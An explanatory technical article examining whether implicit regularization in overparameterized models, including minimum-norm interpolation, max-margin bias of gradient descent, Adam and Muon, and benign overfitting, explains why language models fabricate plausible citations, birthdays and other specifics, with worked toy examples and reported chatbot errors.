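# Implicit regularization and why overparameterized language models fabricate plausible details

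## Fabricated specifics and the proposed explanation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state plausible but false details, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper, a wrong date of birth, or the title of a dissertation that doesn't exist. Most writers call this hallucination, a word that also covers other kinds of error. One proposed explanation comes from the theory of overparameterized learning, the study of models with enough adjustable numbers to fit their training data exactly in many different ways. Theorists have found that training tends to settle on particular fits, often simple ones, even when the training objective contains no term for simplicity. They call this implicit regularization, or implicit bias. According to the proposed explanation, the same tendency lets a model handle new questions well and leads it to fill gaps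 with plausible inventions.

Suppose an economist has published four papers on rural credit, and a user asks a model, with web search switched off, for her paper on loan repayment. The model returns a title ("Collateral and Repayment in Village Credit Markets"), a co-author who works on village lending, a respectable development journal, and the year 2011. The paper does not exist, although the journal and co-author are real and the year falls in the middle of her career.

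This economist is hypothetical, but NZ Herald (2023) described a similar documented case. David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. It named an article by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, "A Theory of Economic History", which it dated to 1969, placed in the *Journal of Economic History* and credited with over 30,000 citations. North and Thomas are real economic historians, but the article does not exist. ChatGPT did better with famous work. In Economist Writing Every Day's *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* (2023), it correctly cited Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory" and Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*. Invented references were common in those early models. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) reported in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations* that GPT-3.5 invented more than 30% of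 its citations. Hallucination rates have fallen a good deal since.

An explanation has to cover four features of the economist's case. The answer has the right form, with a title, a co-author, a journal and a year. The detail is specific, although a vaguer answer ("she has written on repayment") would have been safer. The detail is also false. Finally, the model gives this answer instead of abstaining, which would mean saying "I don't know". A fabrication is a specific, well-formed and false detail that a model states as fact.

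Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example with all four features in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. All three were wrong, and none abstained. The form of an answer can also be only partly right. Claude's "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" sounds like a fund, but its initials are not PGGB.

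### How a language model learns and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the string DEEPSEEK may enter a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

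To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. After "published in the Journal of", the probability might be split among "Development", "Political" and "Economic", and the software adds one of them to the answer.

Some of the specificity comes from this step alone. A model may spread its probability thinly over all the days of the year, and the output will still be a single date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, reports asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Someone who read only one of those answers could not have told from it that the next attempt would give a different date.

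The numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities are its parameters, or weights. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Training adjusts them to reduce a training loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts its training text. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of it. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms); if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It works out, for every parameter at once, which small change would reduce the loss, makes that change, and starts again on more text.

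The loss measures how well the model predicts text and has no separate term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false and consists only of examples of fluent language. The loss also depends only on text in the training set. If no training document mentions a paper by the economist on loan repayment, no term in the loss directly fixes the model's answer to a question about one. That answer is a by-product of fitting the parameters to other text.

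Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining runs gradient descent over a very large collection of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers or documents about a new subject. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people or programs score them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The later stages can teach a model to abstain, although scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" push it back towards guessing.

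### Arbitrary facts and neighbouring errors

A child who has learned how English forms plurals can give the plural of a noun she has never heard before, because plurals are rule-governed and can be predicted from other examples. Knowing other people's birthdays would not help her work out a stranger's. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no rule predicts it from other facts, so a person or a model can only store it or look it up.

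Kalai and colleagues define the notion precisely. Each question $c$ has a set of possible answers $\mathcal{R}_c$, and one correct answer $a_c$ drawn from it uniformly at random, independently of the correct answers to all other questions. For a birthday in a fixed format, the set has 365 members, 364 of them wrong. Because the answers are independent, a model that learned every other birthday would be no better able to guess this one. OpenAI compares this with image recognition. An algorithm can learn to label photographs "cat" or "dog", but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, no algorithm, however advanced, could avoid errors.

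Many facts fall between the plural and the birthday because they are partly predictable. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a surname ending in "-kov", which makes a Russian birthplace more likely but not certain. Citations are also partly predictable. The economist's field narrows down the topic, the likely journals and the likely co-authors, and her career narrows down the year, but these don't determine exactly which title she published, with whom or when. An invented citation can therefore get every predictable detail right and be wrong only about the rest, which is a large part of why readers believe it.

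Other errors can look like fabrication but have different causes. A model may copy a mistake from its training data. If a widely read web page had credited the economist with a paper she never wrote, a model that repeated the claim would have reproduced its source accurately, and the data would need correcting. Common misconceptions belong to this group. A model may also misread a document the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized said the regulator approved it in 2019. The article contained the correct fact, so a gap in the model's stored knowledge cannot explain the error. Specialists call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text and extrinsic if it goes beyond that text, as the claim about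 the economist's paper does.

Published definitions do not exactly match the word "fabrication". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reserves "factual fabrication" for output that appears factual but that no known evidence can verify, and puts output that contradicts established knowledge in a separate class. The economist's paper would belong to the first class and a wrong birthday for a well-documented person to the second, although both may well arise in the same way, from a model filling a slot with something of the right type. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses a narrower category, "confabulation", for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right mutation on one run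 and a neighbouring one on the next. Kalai's three birthdays also fit that description. If a model instead gave every unfamiliar person with a surname ending in "-kov" a Russian birthplace on every run, the wrong birthplaces would not be confabulations, but they would still be fabrications. The proposed explanation therefore has to cover inventions that stay the same across runs as well as those that change.

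### The five premises

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, come closest to stating the proposal outright. They fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious people. When the training sentences linked living in Paris with speaking French, a model that learned only that Raul lives in Paris inferred that he speaks French, which is reasonable. When the sentences instead linked where people live with the programming language they use, the model inferred in the same way that "Raul codes in Java", without good grounds. Huang and colleagues attribute both inferences to a single mechanism, which they trace to the implicit bias of gradient descent. Their evidence concerns facts added by fine-tuning, and extending the idea to fabrication in general requires five premises.

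1. The model has capacity to spare, so many different fits are possible. Many settings of the parameters would reproduce the economist's four real papers equally well, and those settings can disagree about a fifth. Linear regression is the cleanest case. As *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) sets out, once there are more parameters than training examples, there are typically infinitely many exact fits.

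2. Training selects a simple one. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at the exact fit with the smallest weights. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) describes the general point: the choice of optimization algorithm steers the result towards particular small-weight fits without any explicit penalty. In a language model, a simple fit would presumably be one that handles the economist largely with patterns it also uses for thousands of other economists, and keeps little that is peculiar to her.

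3. That fit gives unseen cases an answer of the right kind. A question about her repayment paper activates the shared patterns, and these produce a title in the style of the field, a co-author from the field and a journal that publishes such work. The answer is neither gibberish nor a blank.

4. For arbitrary facts such an answer is usually wrong. Thousands of titles would suit a development economist interested in repayment. At most a handful of them belong to papers she wrote.

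5. Nothing in the fit marks the answer as unsupported. The same parameters generate the titles of her four real papers and the title of the invented one, and all five come out in the same confident form.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why the fabricated details are specific and have the right form, premise 4 explains why they are false, and premise 5 explains why the model doesn't abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025) derive errors on arbitrary facts without relying on next-word prediction or a particular kind of neural network, so a reader could accept premise 4 on their grounds and still reject the explanation based on spare capacity and simple fits. The fact that models invent birthdays is therefore weak evidence for implicit regularization. This explanation differs from its rivals in its premises about spare capacity and the choice among fits, and in the link it draws from that choice to the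 model's output on unseen cases.

### What would count against each premise

Researchers can measure whether a model has spare capacity. If they estimated how much information it can store and found that its training data contained far more arbitrary facts than would fit, its errors about the economist might come from a lack of capacity rather than from which of many exact fits training selected. Persistent failure to reproduce facts that the training data repeated many times would also suggest a lack of capacity.

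Testing the second premise requires models that fit the training data equally well but reached different fits. Grokking, which *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) analyses, provides such pairs. In grokking, a network reaches near-zero training error but still does badly on new cases for many more training steps, until its error on new cases drops sharply while its training error stays close to zero. Snapshots from before and after the drop are different fits that match the training data almost equally well. If such pairs, or models trained with different optimizers, invented the same details at the same rate, the choice among fits would explain little about fabrication. It would also count against the premise if training regularly settled on fits that were complicated by every reasonable measure.

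If premise 3 is right, invented details should follow the patterns in the training data, and an experimenter who controls the data can test this. Wang and colleagues built a suitable dataset of profiles of 20,000 fictitious people, in which a surname determines an attribute such as birth city with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute is random. The experimenter raises $\rho$ and asks the model about people who were not in the training set. It would be a serious problem for the premise if the invented attributes did not track the surname more closely as $\rho$ rose, or if the model responded to unfamiliar names mostly with nonsense or with whole records copied from someone else.

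For a perfectly arbitrary fact, premise 4 is nearly a matter of arithmetic. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, and no experiment will change that. The premise could still be irrelevant, though. If models fabricated just as often about rule-governed matters, or about facts that their training text repeats hundreds of times, the arbitrariness of the fact would not be what makes the answers wrong.

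Premise 5 has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the model's text doesn't mark unsupported answers because training never required it to. On the strong reading, the model has no usable trace of the difference between the economist's real papers and the invented one. A method that reliably told the two apart from the model's internal activity, or from how its answers vary over repeated attempts, would refute the strong reading but not the weak one. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found signals of this kind. The choice of test questions also matters. Birthdays may be an easy case, since a model with no information gives a different date each time, whereas a strong association, such as that between surname and birthplace, can produce the same wrong answer on every attempt.

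## Which fit gradient descent chooses: minimum-norm interpolation

Premise 2 is that training selects a simple fit from the many possible ones. For linear regression, this is a theorem with a short proof. A linear model computes a score as a weighted sum of an input's features. The $n$ training inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column for each of $d$ features, and their labels form a vector $y$. A weight vector $w$ interpolates, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, when $Xw = y$. These are $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, so the many exact fits of premise 1 exist whenever $d$ is larger than $n$ and no training input is a linear combination of the others.

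A norm is a measure of a vector's size. The minimum-norm interpolator, which Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, define for any norm, is the exact fit whose norm is smallest:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\{\|w\| : Xw = y\}$$

The "smallest weights" in premise 2 are smallest in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

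### Why gradient descent from zero finds the smallest fit

The squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\|Xw - y\|^2$ contains no term for the size of $w$. Its gradient is $X^\top(Xw - y)$. The vector $Xw - y$ lists the current errors, one per training example, and multiplying by $X^\top$ adds up the training inputs, each weighted by its error. So every step of gradient descent adds some combination of training inputs to $w$. If $w$ starts at zero, it always remains such a combination, so $w = X^\top a$ for some list $a$ of $n$ numbers. The set of all these combinations is the span of the training inputs, and the proof in *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) relies on the fact that gradient descent never leaves it.

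With a small enough step size the errors shrink to zero, so the end point satisfies both $w = X^\top a$ and $Xw = y$. Putting the first equation into the second gives $XX^\top a = y$, and therefore

$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

Every other exact fit has a larger norm than $w$. Any such fit can be written as $w + v$ with $v \neq 0$. Since $w$ and $w + v$ both fit the data, $Xv = 0$. Then $w^\top v = a^\top X v = 0$, so $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, and by Pythagoras $\|w + v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2 > \|w\|^2$.

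Gradient descent never changes the part of $w$ outside the span, so it ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describe this bias as staying close to the initial weights in Euclidean distance. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which need not be small, so for a linear model the theory would predict the exact fit that changes those weights least.

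### Economists with shared and private features

A small example connects this to fabrication. Suppose the training set consists of $n$ economists. They all share the feature "economist", and each has one private feature that nobody else has. Each also has a label $y_i$, which is +1 if she has published in a certain journal and −1 if she has not. Call the weight on the shared feature $c$ and the private weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$. An exact fit needs $c + p_i = y_i$ for every economist, so $c$ can take any value as long as each private weight makes up the difference.

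A new economist has the shared feature and a private feature that never occurred in training. No training example moved the weight on that private feature, so it is still zero and her score is $c$. The exact fits all give the same score to each person in the training set, but their scores for her can differ by any amount.

The minimum Euclidean norm settles the matter. It picks the $c$ that minimizes $c^2 + \sum_i (y_i - c)^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

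$$c = \frac{s}{n+1}$$

where $s$ is the sum of the labels. This is the average of the $n$ labels and one extra zero.

| Labels in training | Score of a new economist | Private weights |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 1, −1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1/4 | 3/4, 3/4, −5/4 |

In the last row the model reproduces all three labels, including the exception's. Her private weight of −5/4 outweighs the shared weight and brings her score down to −1. That weight affects no one else, so a stranger's score still leans towards the majority. With 100 economists, 90 of them labelled +1, the stranger's score is 80/101, or about 0.79, close to the group average of 0.8. A person who shares no feature with anyone in the training set scores 0.

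The preference for the shared feature comes from the steps of gradient descent. With labels (+1, +1), both examples push the shared weight up and only one pushes each private weight, so the shared weight grows twice as fast. The ratio stays at two to one until the scores reach 1, when the shared weight is 2/3 and each private weight is 1/3. In a group of $n$, with very small steps, the shared weight approaches its final value $n+1$ times as fast as the model learns how individuals differ from the average. For 100 economists, by the time the shared weight has covered 99% of the distance, the model has learned less than 5% of those individual differences.

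A model that stopped early would get many of the exceptions wrong but would give the stranger nearly the same score, so the example depends less on exact fitting than the theorem does. This helps the proposed explanation, because language models often see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. For this reason, Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, decline to treat large-scale pretraining as a standard case of overparameterized learning.

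### Weak scores and definite answers

The stranger's score is always closer to zero than the scores of the people in the training set, since $s/(n+1)$ can never reach 1 or −1. The minimum Euclidean norm alone therefore predicts bland answers about strangers, so something else must contribute to fabricated citations, which are not bland.

The gap is easier to see if the model has one output per journal, with a target of 1 for the journal in which an economist published and 0 for the rest. Suppose that two of four economists published in a development journal, one in a political economy journal and one in an economic history journal. The same formula applies to each output separately, and a new economist scores 2/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for the three journals. A marine biology journal, in which none of the four published, scores 0. These scores are the journals' frequencies in the group, shrunk by a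 fifth. If the software prints the journal with the highest score, the reader sees the development journal but can't tell that its score was 2/5 rather than 1.

If the model predicts birthdays instead of journals, and the four economists have different birthdays, each of those dates scores 1/5 for the stranger and the other 361 score 0. The output will still be a single date, as it was when DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Kalai's birthday.

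So the shared features make the answer the right type, and converting scores into an output makes it specific. This model can only return an answer that belongs to someone in the training set, so if the answer were a paper's title, it would copy a colleague's. But a language model composes a title token by token and can combine pieces of several people's titles into one that nobody wrote.

### What changes with cross-entropy

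Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which behaves differently from the squared loss. With two possible labels it becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the score multiplied by the correct label. A larger $u$ always lowers this loss, so once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights keeps lowering the loss, and no finite set of weights minimizes it.

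Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. They assumed that some linear classifier gets every training example right. This holds whenever an exact fit exists, since, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out, the minimum-norm interpolator is itself such a classifier. Under gradient descent the weights after $t$ steps are then

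$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges to that of $\hat{w}$. This is the maximum-margin direction: for weights of a given length, it makes the lowest correct-side score in the training set as high as possible. The reason lies in the exponential in the loss. As the scores rise, the examples with the lowest scores come to dominate the gradient, and each step mostly improves those. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), maximum margin "plays the same role" for classification as minimum norm does for regression. One difference is that the starting point no longer affects the final direction.

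For the economists, the two solutions are the same. Soudry and colleagues require $\hat{w}$ to be a combination of the vectors $y_i x_i$ with no negative coefficients, and every example with a positive coefficient must score exactly 1 on its correct side. The minimum-norm fit meets both conditions, because it fits every label exactly and its coefficients, $1 - y_i s/(n+1)$, are all positive. The new economist's score is therefore still 2/3 of her colleagues' when the labels are (+1, +1), and 1/4 when they are (+1, +1, −1).

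The scale keeps growing, and with it the model's confidence. The logistic loss treats $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ as the probability of the label +1. Suppose training continues until everyone in the training set scores 10 or −10. With labels (+1, +1, −1), the stranger then scores 2.5, a probability of about 92%, even though a third of the economists the model learned from were exceptions. With labels (+1, +1), the probability is 99.9%. Only a score of exactly 0, from an evenly split group or a person who shares no feature with anyone, stays at 50%. Cross-entropy can thus turn a slight lean into near certainty without any evidence about the stranger herself. This happens slowly because the weights grow logarithmically, so after a million steps they are only about twice as large as after a thousand.

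Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a real network. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and kept training it long after it had fitted the training set. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but became more confident in those that remained. Their theory predicts this rise whenever the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one held-out example.

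With more than two labels, the model produces one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If each training input has a single correct label, Soudry and colleagues' result carries over, and the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by a margin. But in text, the same words can have many continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", but not "run".

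Thrampoulidis analysed a linear softmax model in which each context has a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Gradient descent splits the weights into two parts. One part stays finite and matches the frequencies in the data. If "doctor" follows a context three times as often as "lawyer", their scores end up differing by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The other part grows without limit in a maximum-margin direction. It drives the probability of every token that never followed that context towards zero, so training pushes the model towards certainty about which tokens can come next, but not about which one will.

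The theorem covers only contexts in the training set. Extending it to an unfamiliar economist means assuming that a question about her has nearly the same embedding as questions about other economists. Then the model should nearly rule out tokens that never appear in such answers and spread its probability over those that do, as premise 3 requires. The guarantee that such solutions exist also requires more embedding dimensions than distinct contexts. No large language model comes close to this, although Thrampoulidis notes that non-linear models could compensate with extra parameters elsewhere.

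### Other optimizers, other norms

The preference for a small Euclidean norm is specific to gradient descent. For regression, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, explain how to obtain a family of other norms by using mirror descent, a variant that measures distance between weight vectors differently. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that even changing a setting such as the step size can alter the bias of some algorithms.

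The choice of fit makes a large difference to the scores of people outside the training set. For four economists with labels (+1, +1, +1, −1), the maximum-margin solutions under three different norms all classify the training examples correctly, with scores of exactly 1 or −1.

| Norm | Method that favours it | Score of a new economist |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time | 1 |
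| Euclidean | Gradient descent | 2/5 |
| Largest absolute weight (max norm) | Adam without its stability constant | 0 |

The first solution puts a weight of 1 on "economist" and treats the fourth person as an exception, so it predicts the majority's answer for a stranger at full strength. The last solution puts no weight on the shared feature and memorizes all four people separately, so it makes no prediction about the stranger.

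This is awkward for the proposed explanation, because Adam is the standard optimizer in deep learning. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size plus a small stability constant, $\epsilon$. While gradients are large compared with $\epsilon$, all weights move at roughly the same speed, so the shared feature loses the advantage it had under gradient descent. Once gradients are small compared with $\epsilon$, the steps become proportional to the gradient again. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long each phase lasts. If the step size shrinks with the square root of the step number, the time before updates become gradient-like grows only as the square of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The classifier takes far longer to shift to the solution gradient descent would choose, because that time grows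 as a power of $1/\epsilon$. At the usual setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is about 18 and $1/\epsilon$ is 100 million, so a training run of ordinary length could well end with the max-norm solution.

Batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean solution if it processes one example at a time, and the max-norm solution if it processes the whole dataset at every step. Language models train on batch sizes between these two extremes.

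Muon, a newer optimizer that developers use for language models, raises the same problem. In its ideal form, it favours weight matrices with a small spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The practical version approximates the ideal update in a fixed number of rounds and adds a stabilizing constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version ends up at the same Euclidean solution as gradient descent. However, their guarantee for the logistic loss without momentum assumes very small steps. At Muon's default settings, with training inputs of length 1, the steps must be smaller than a billionth, so the guarantee is weak evidence about where a real run stops.

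Most of these results concern linear models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to a class of non-linear networks, but only when the step size decays during training. Even then, it guarantees only points that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, not the maximum itself. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) emphasizes that knowing the norm would not be enough to predict how well a model does on new cases, which depends on how the norm suits the data. In the four-economist example, the score of 1 is the best of the three if nearly all economists publish in the journal, but a poor one if half of them don't.

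### A bias that no norm describes

The way a model is built also affects which fit it reaches. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a table. Their main example has only four cells:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the four entries are themselves the weights and all start at zero, gradient descent leaves the missing one at 0, because no training example involves it. That value also minimizes the Euclidean, spectral and nuclear norms (an earlier conjecture had proposed the last of these for models of this kind). Razin and Cohen instead wrote the table as a product of two or more matrices and trained those, as in a neural network with several layers but no non-linear steps. From a random start close to zero, with probability at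 least one half, the missing entry grows towards infinity as the loss goes to zero. Every norm of the table grows with it, so training can't be minimizing any of them.

The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, and gradient descent does move the table toward a lower rank. In a two-by-two table of rank one, the products along the two diagonals are equal. Here one product is always 0 and the other is 1, so no finite value of the missing entry makes them equal, but a large value brings the table close to rank one. If the missing entry is 10, changing the 0 to 0.1 would make the products equal, and if it is 1,000, changing the 0 to 0.001 would. Razin and Cohen suggest that a preference for low rank describes the bias better than any norm. In their example, that preference produces an extreme value for the one cell the data contain nothing about, where the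 minimum-norm fit would have put a zero.

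## Benign overfitting and the difference between noise and arbitrary facts

Deep networks often predict well on new cases even after fitting noisy data exactly, which means reproducing every training label, including the wrong ones. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Statistics textbooks long warned against exact fits because a model that matched every error would carry those errors over to new cases. Benign overfitting bears on premise 4, that invented answers about arbitrary facts are usually wrong, because the theory's definition of noise also covers facts that no pattern predicts.

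### The theorem for linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm fit predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule. Call the weights of that best rule $w^*$. The noise in a label $y$ is whatever the rule leaves unexplained, $y - x^\top w^*$. The excess risk of the fitted weights $\hat w$ is the extra squared error they make on new cases:

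$$\mathcal{E}(\hat w) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - x^\top \hat w)^2 - (y - x^\top w^*)^2\right]$$

Whether this is small depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of the inputs along a set of uncorrelated directions. A feature that is zero for nearly everyone has a small variance. Write $T_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ for the total variance outside the $k$ largest directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions share that total:

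$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If one of them has almost all of the variance, both ranks are close to 1.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant. If $k^*$ is below a fixed fraction of $n$, the excess risk is at most $c\,(A + B)$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, where

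$$A = \|w^*\|^2\lambda_1 \max\left\{\sqrt{r_0/n},\; r_0/n,\; \sqrt{t/n}\right\}, \qquad B = t\,\sigma_y^2\left(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the scale of the noise, $c$ is another constant, and $t$ can be any positive number up to a fixed fraction of $n$. $A$ is the error in recovering the true pattern from limited data. $B$ is the error from fitting the noise. Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form as $B$, so a better analysis could not remove this term. They call the covariance benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero as $n$ grows.

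These requirements are hard to meet together because the variances must add up to little compared with $n$, yet far more than $n$ directions must have small, similar variances. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance, only a very narrow range of variance patterns meets both requirements. With variances proportional to $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, for example, $\alpha$ must be exactly 1 and $\beta$ greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

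### Where the noise goes

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. For covariances of this shape, Dar and colleagues simplify the cost of fitting the noise to

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{s}{n} + \frac{n}{p-s}\right)$$

up to constants, with $s$ high-variance directions out of $p$. Here that gives 0.01 + 0.01, so fitting all the noise exactly adds only about 2% of the noise variance to the error on new cases.

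The fraction $s/n$ is the usual error from estimating 10 weights from 1,000 noisy examples. The fraction $n/(p-s)$ comes from the 100,000 minor directions. Each training example combines these directions in its own random-looking way, and the fit uses that combination to reproduce the example's noise. A new case overlaps with each training example's combination only about 1/316 as much as the training example overlaps with itself (316 is about the square root of 100,000). A thousand such overlaps with random signs add up to about a tenth, and squaring that gives the 0.01.

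The example of the economists with shared and private features shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose all 100 have published in the journal, but someone mistakenly recorded one as −1. The minimum-norm fit reproduces the mistake by giving that economist a private weight of about −1.97. A stranger's score drops only from 0.99 to 0.97.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic fits

Real networks usually do somewhat worse than this. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit. Its examples include kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large set of features that the software never computes explicitly.

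| Regime | Test error in the limit (regression) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest achievable | Kernel regression with a penalty on large weights |
| Tempered | Finite, but above the lowest achievable | Laplace kernel without a penalty |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | Gaussian kernel without a penalty |

For kernel regression without a penalty, they found that if the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the error settles at $\alpha\sigma^2$, while the best possible error is $\sigma^2$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, fitting the noise raises the error by half, even with unlimited data. The formula rests on a non-rigorous approximation from statistical physics, but it matched their simulations.

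Mallinar and colleagues also trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Networks that fitted every label made more errors on new images when more labels were flipped, and extra data did not remove the effect, so their overfitting was tempered. Networks trained to fit slightly noisy labels failed to learn the correct answer even when it was the same for every input. Stopping training early brought networks close to benign behavior. These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues, whose benign cases mostly have more dimensions than examples, because Mallinar and colleagues held the dimension fixed as they added data. They used moderately sized datasets and did not test language models.

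Stopping training early avoids the damage from fitting noise because the network has not yet fitted it. If the labels were people's birthdays, the network would not have learned those either.

### Other norms and less regular data

If the theorem held only for the Euclidean norm, it would have little relevance to modern training, because Adam and Muon can favour other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* extends it to every $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 1$, including the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$) and the max norm ($p = \infty$). Earlier work on other norms relied on Gaussian inputs, but the new result requires only that the input coordinates be independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

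The conditions are stricter for the max norm. Suppose $N$ minor features, each with variance $v$, are available to fit the noise. For the Euclidean norm, it is roughly enough that $vN$ is far below $n$ and $n$ is far below $N$. For the max norm, the condition is that $vN^2$ is far below $n$. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 minor features, this means $v$ well under 0.01 for the Euclidean norm and well under 0.0000001 for the max norm. The example with variance 0.0001 meets only the Euclidean condition. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, failing the max-norm condition doesn't prove that Adam's fit would be harmful.

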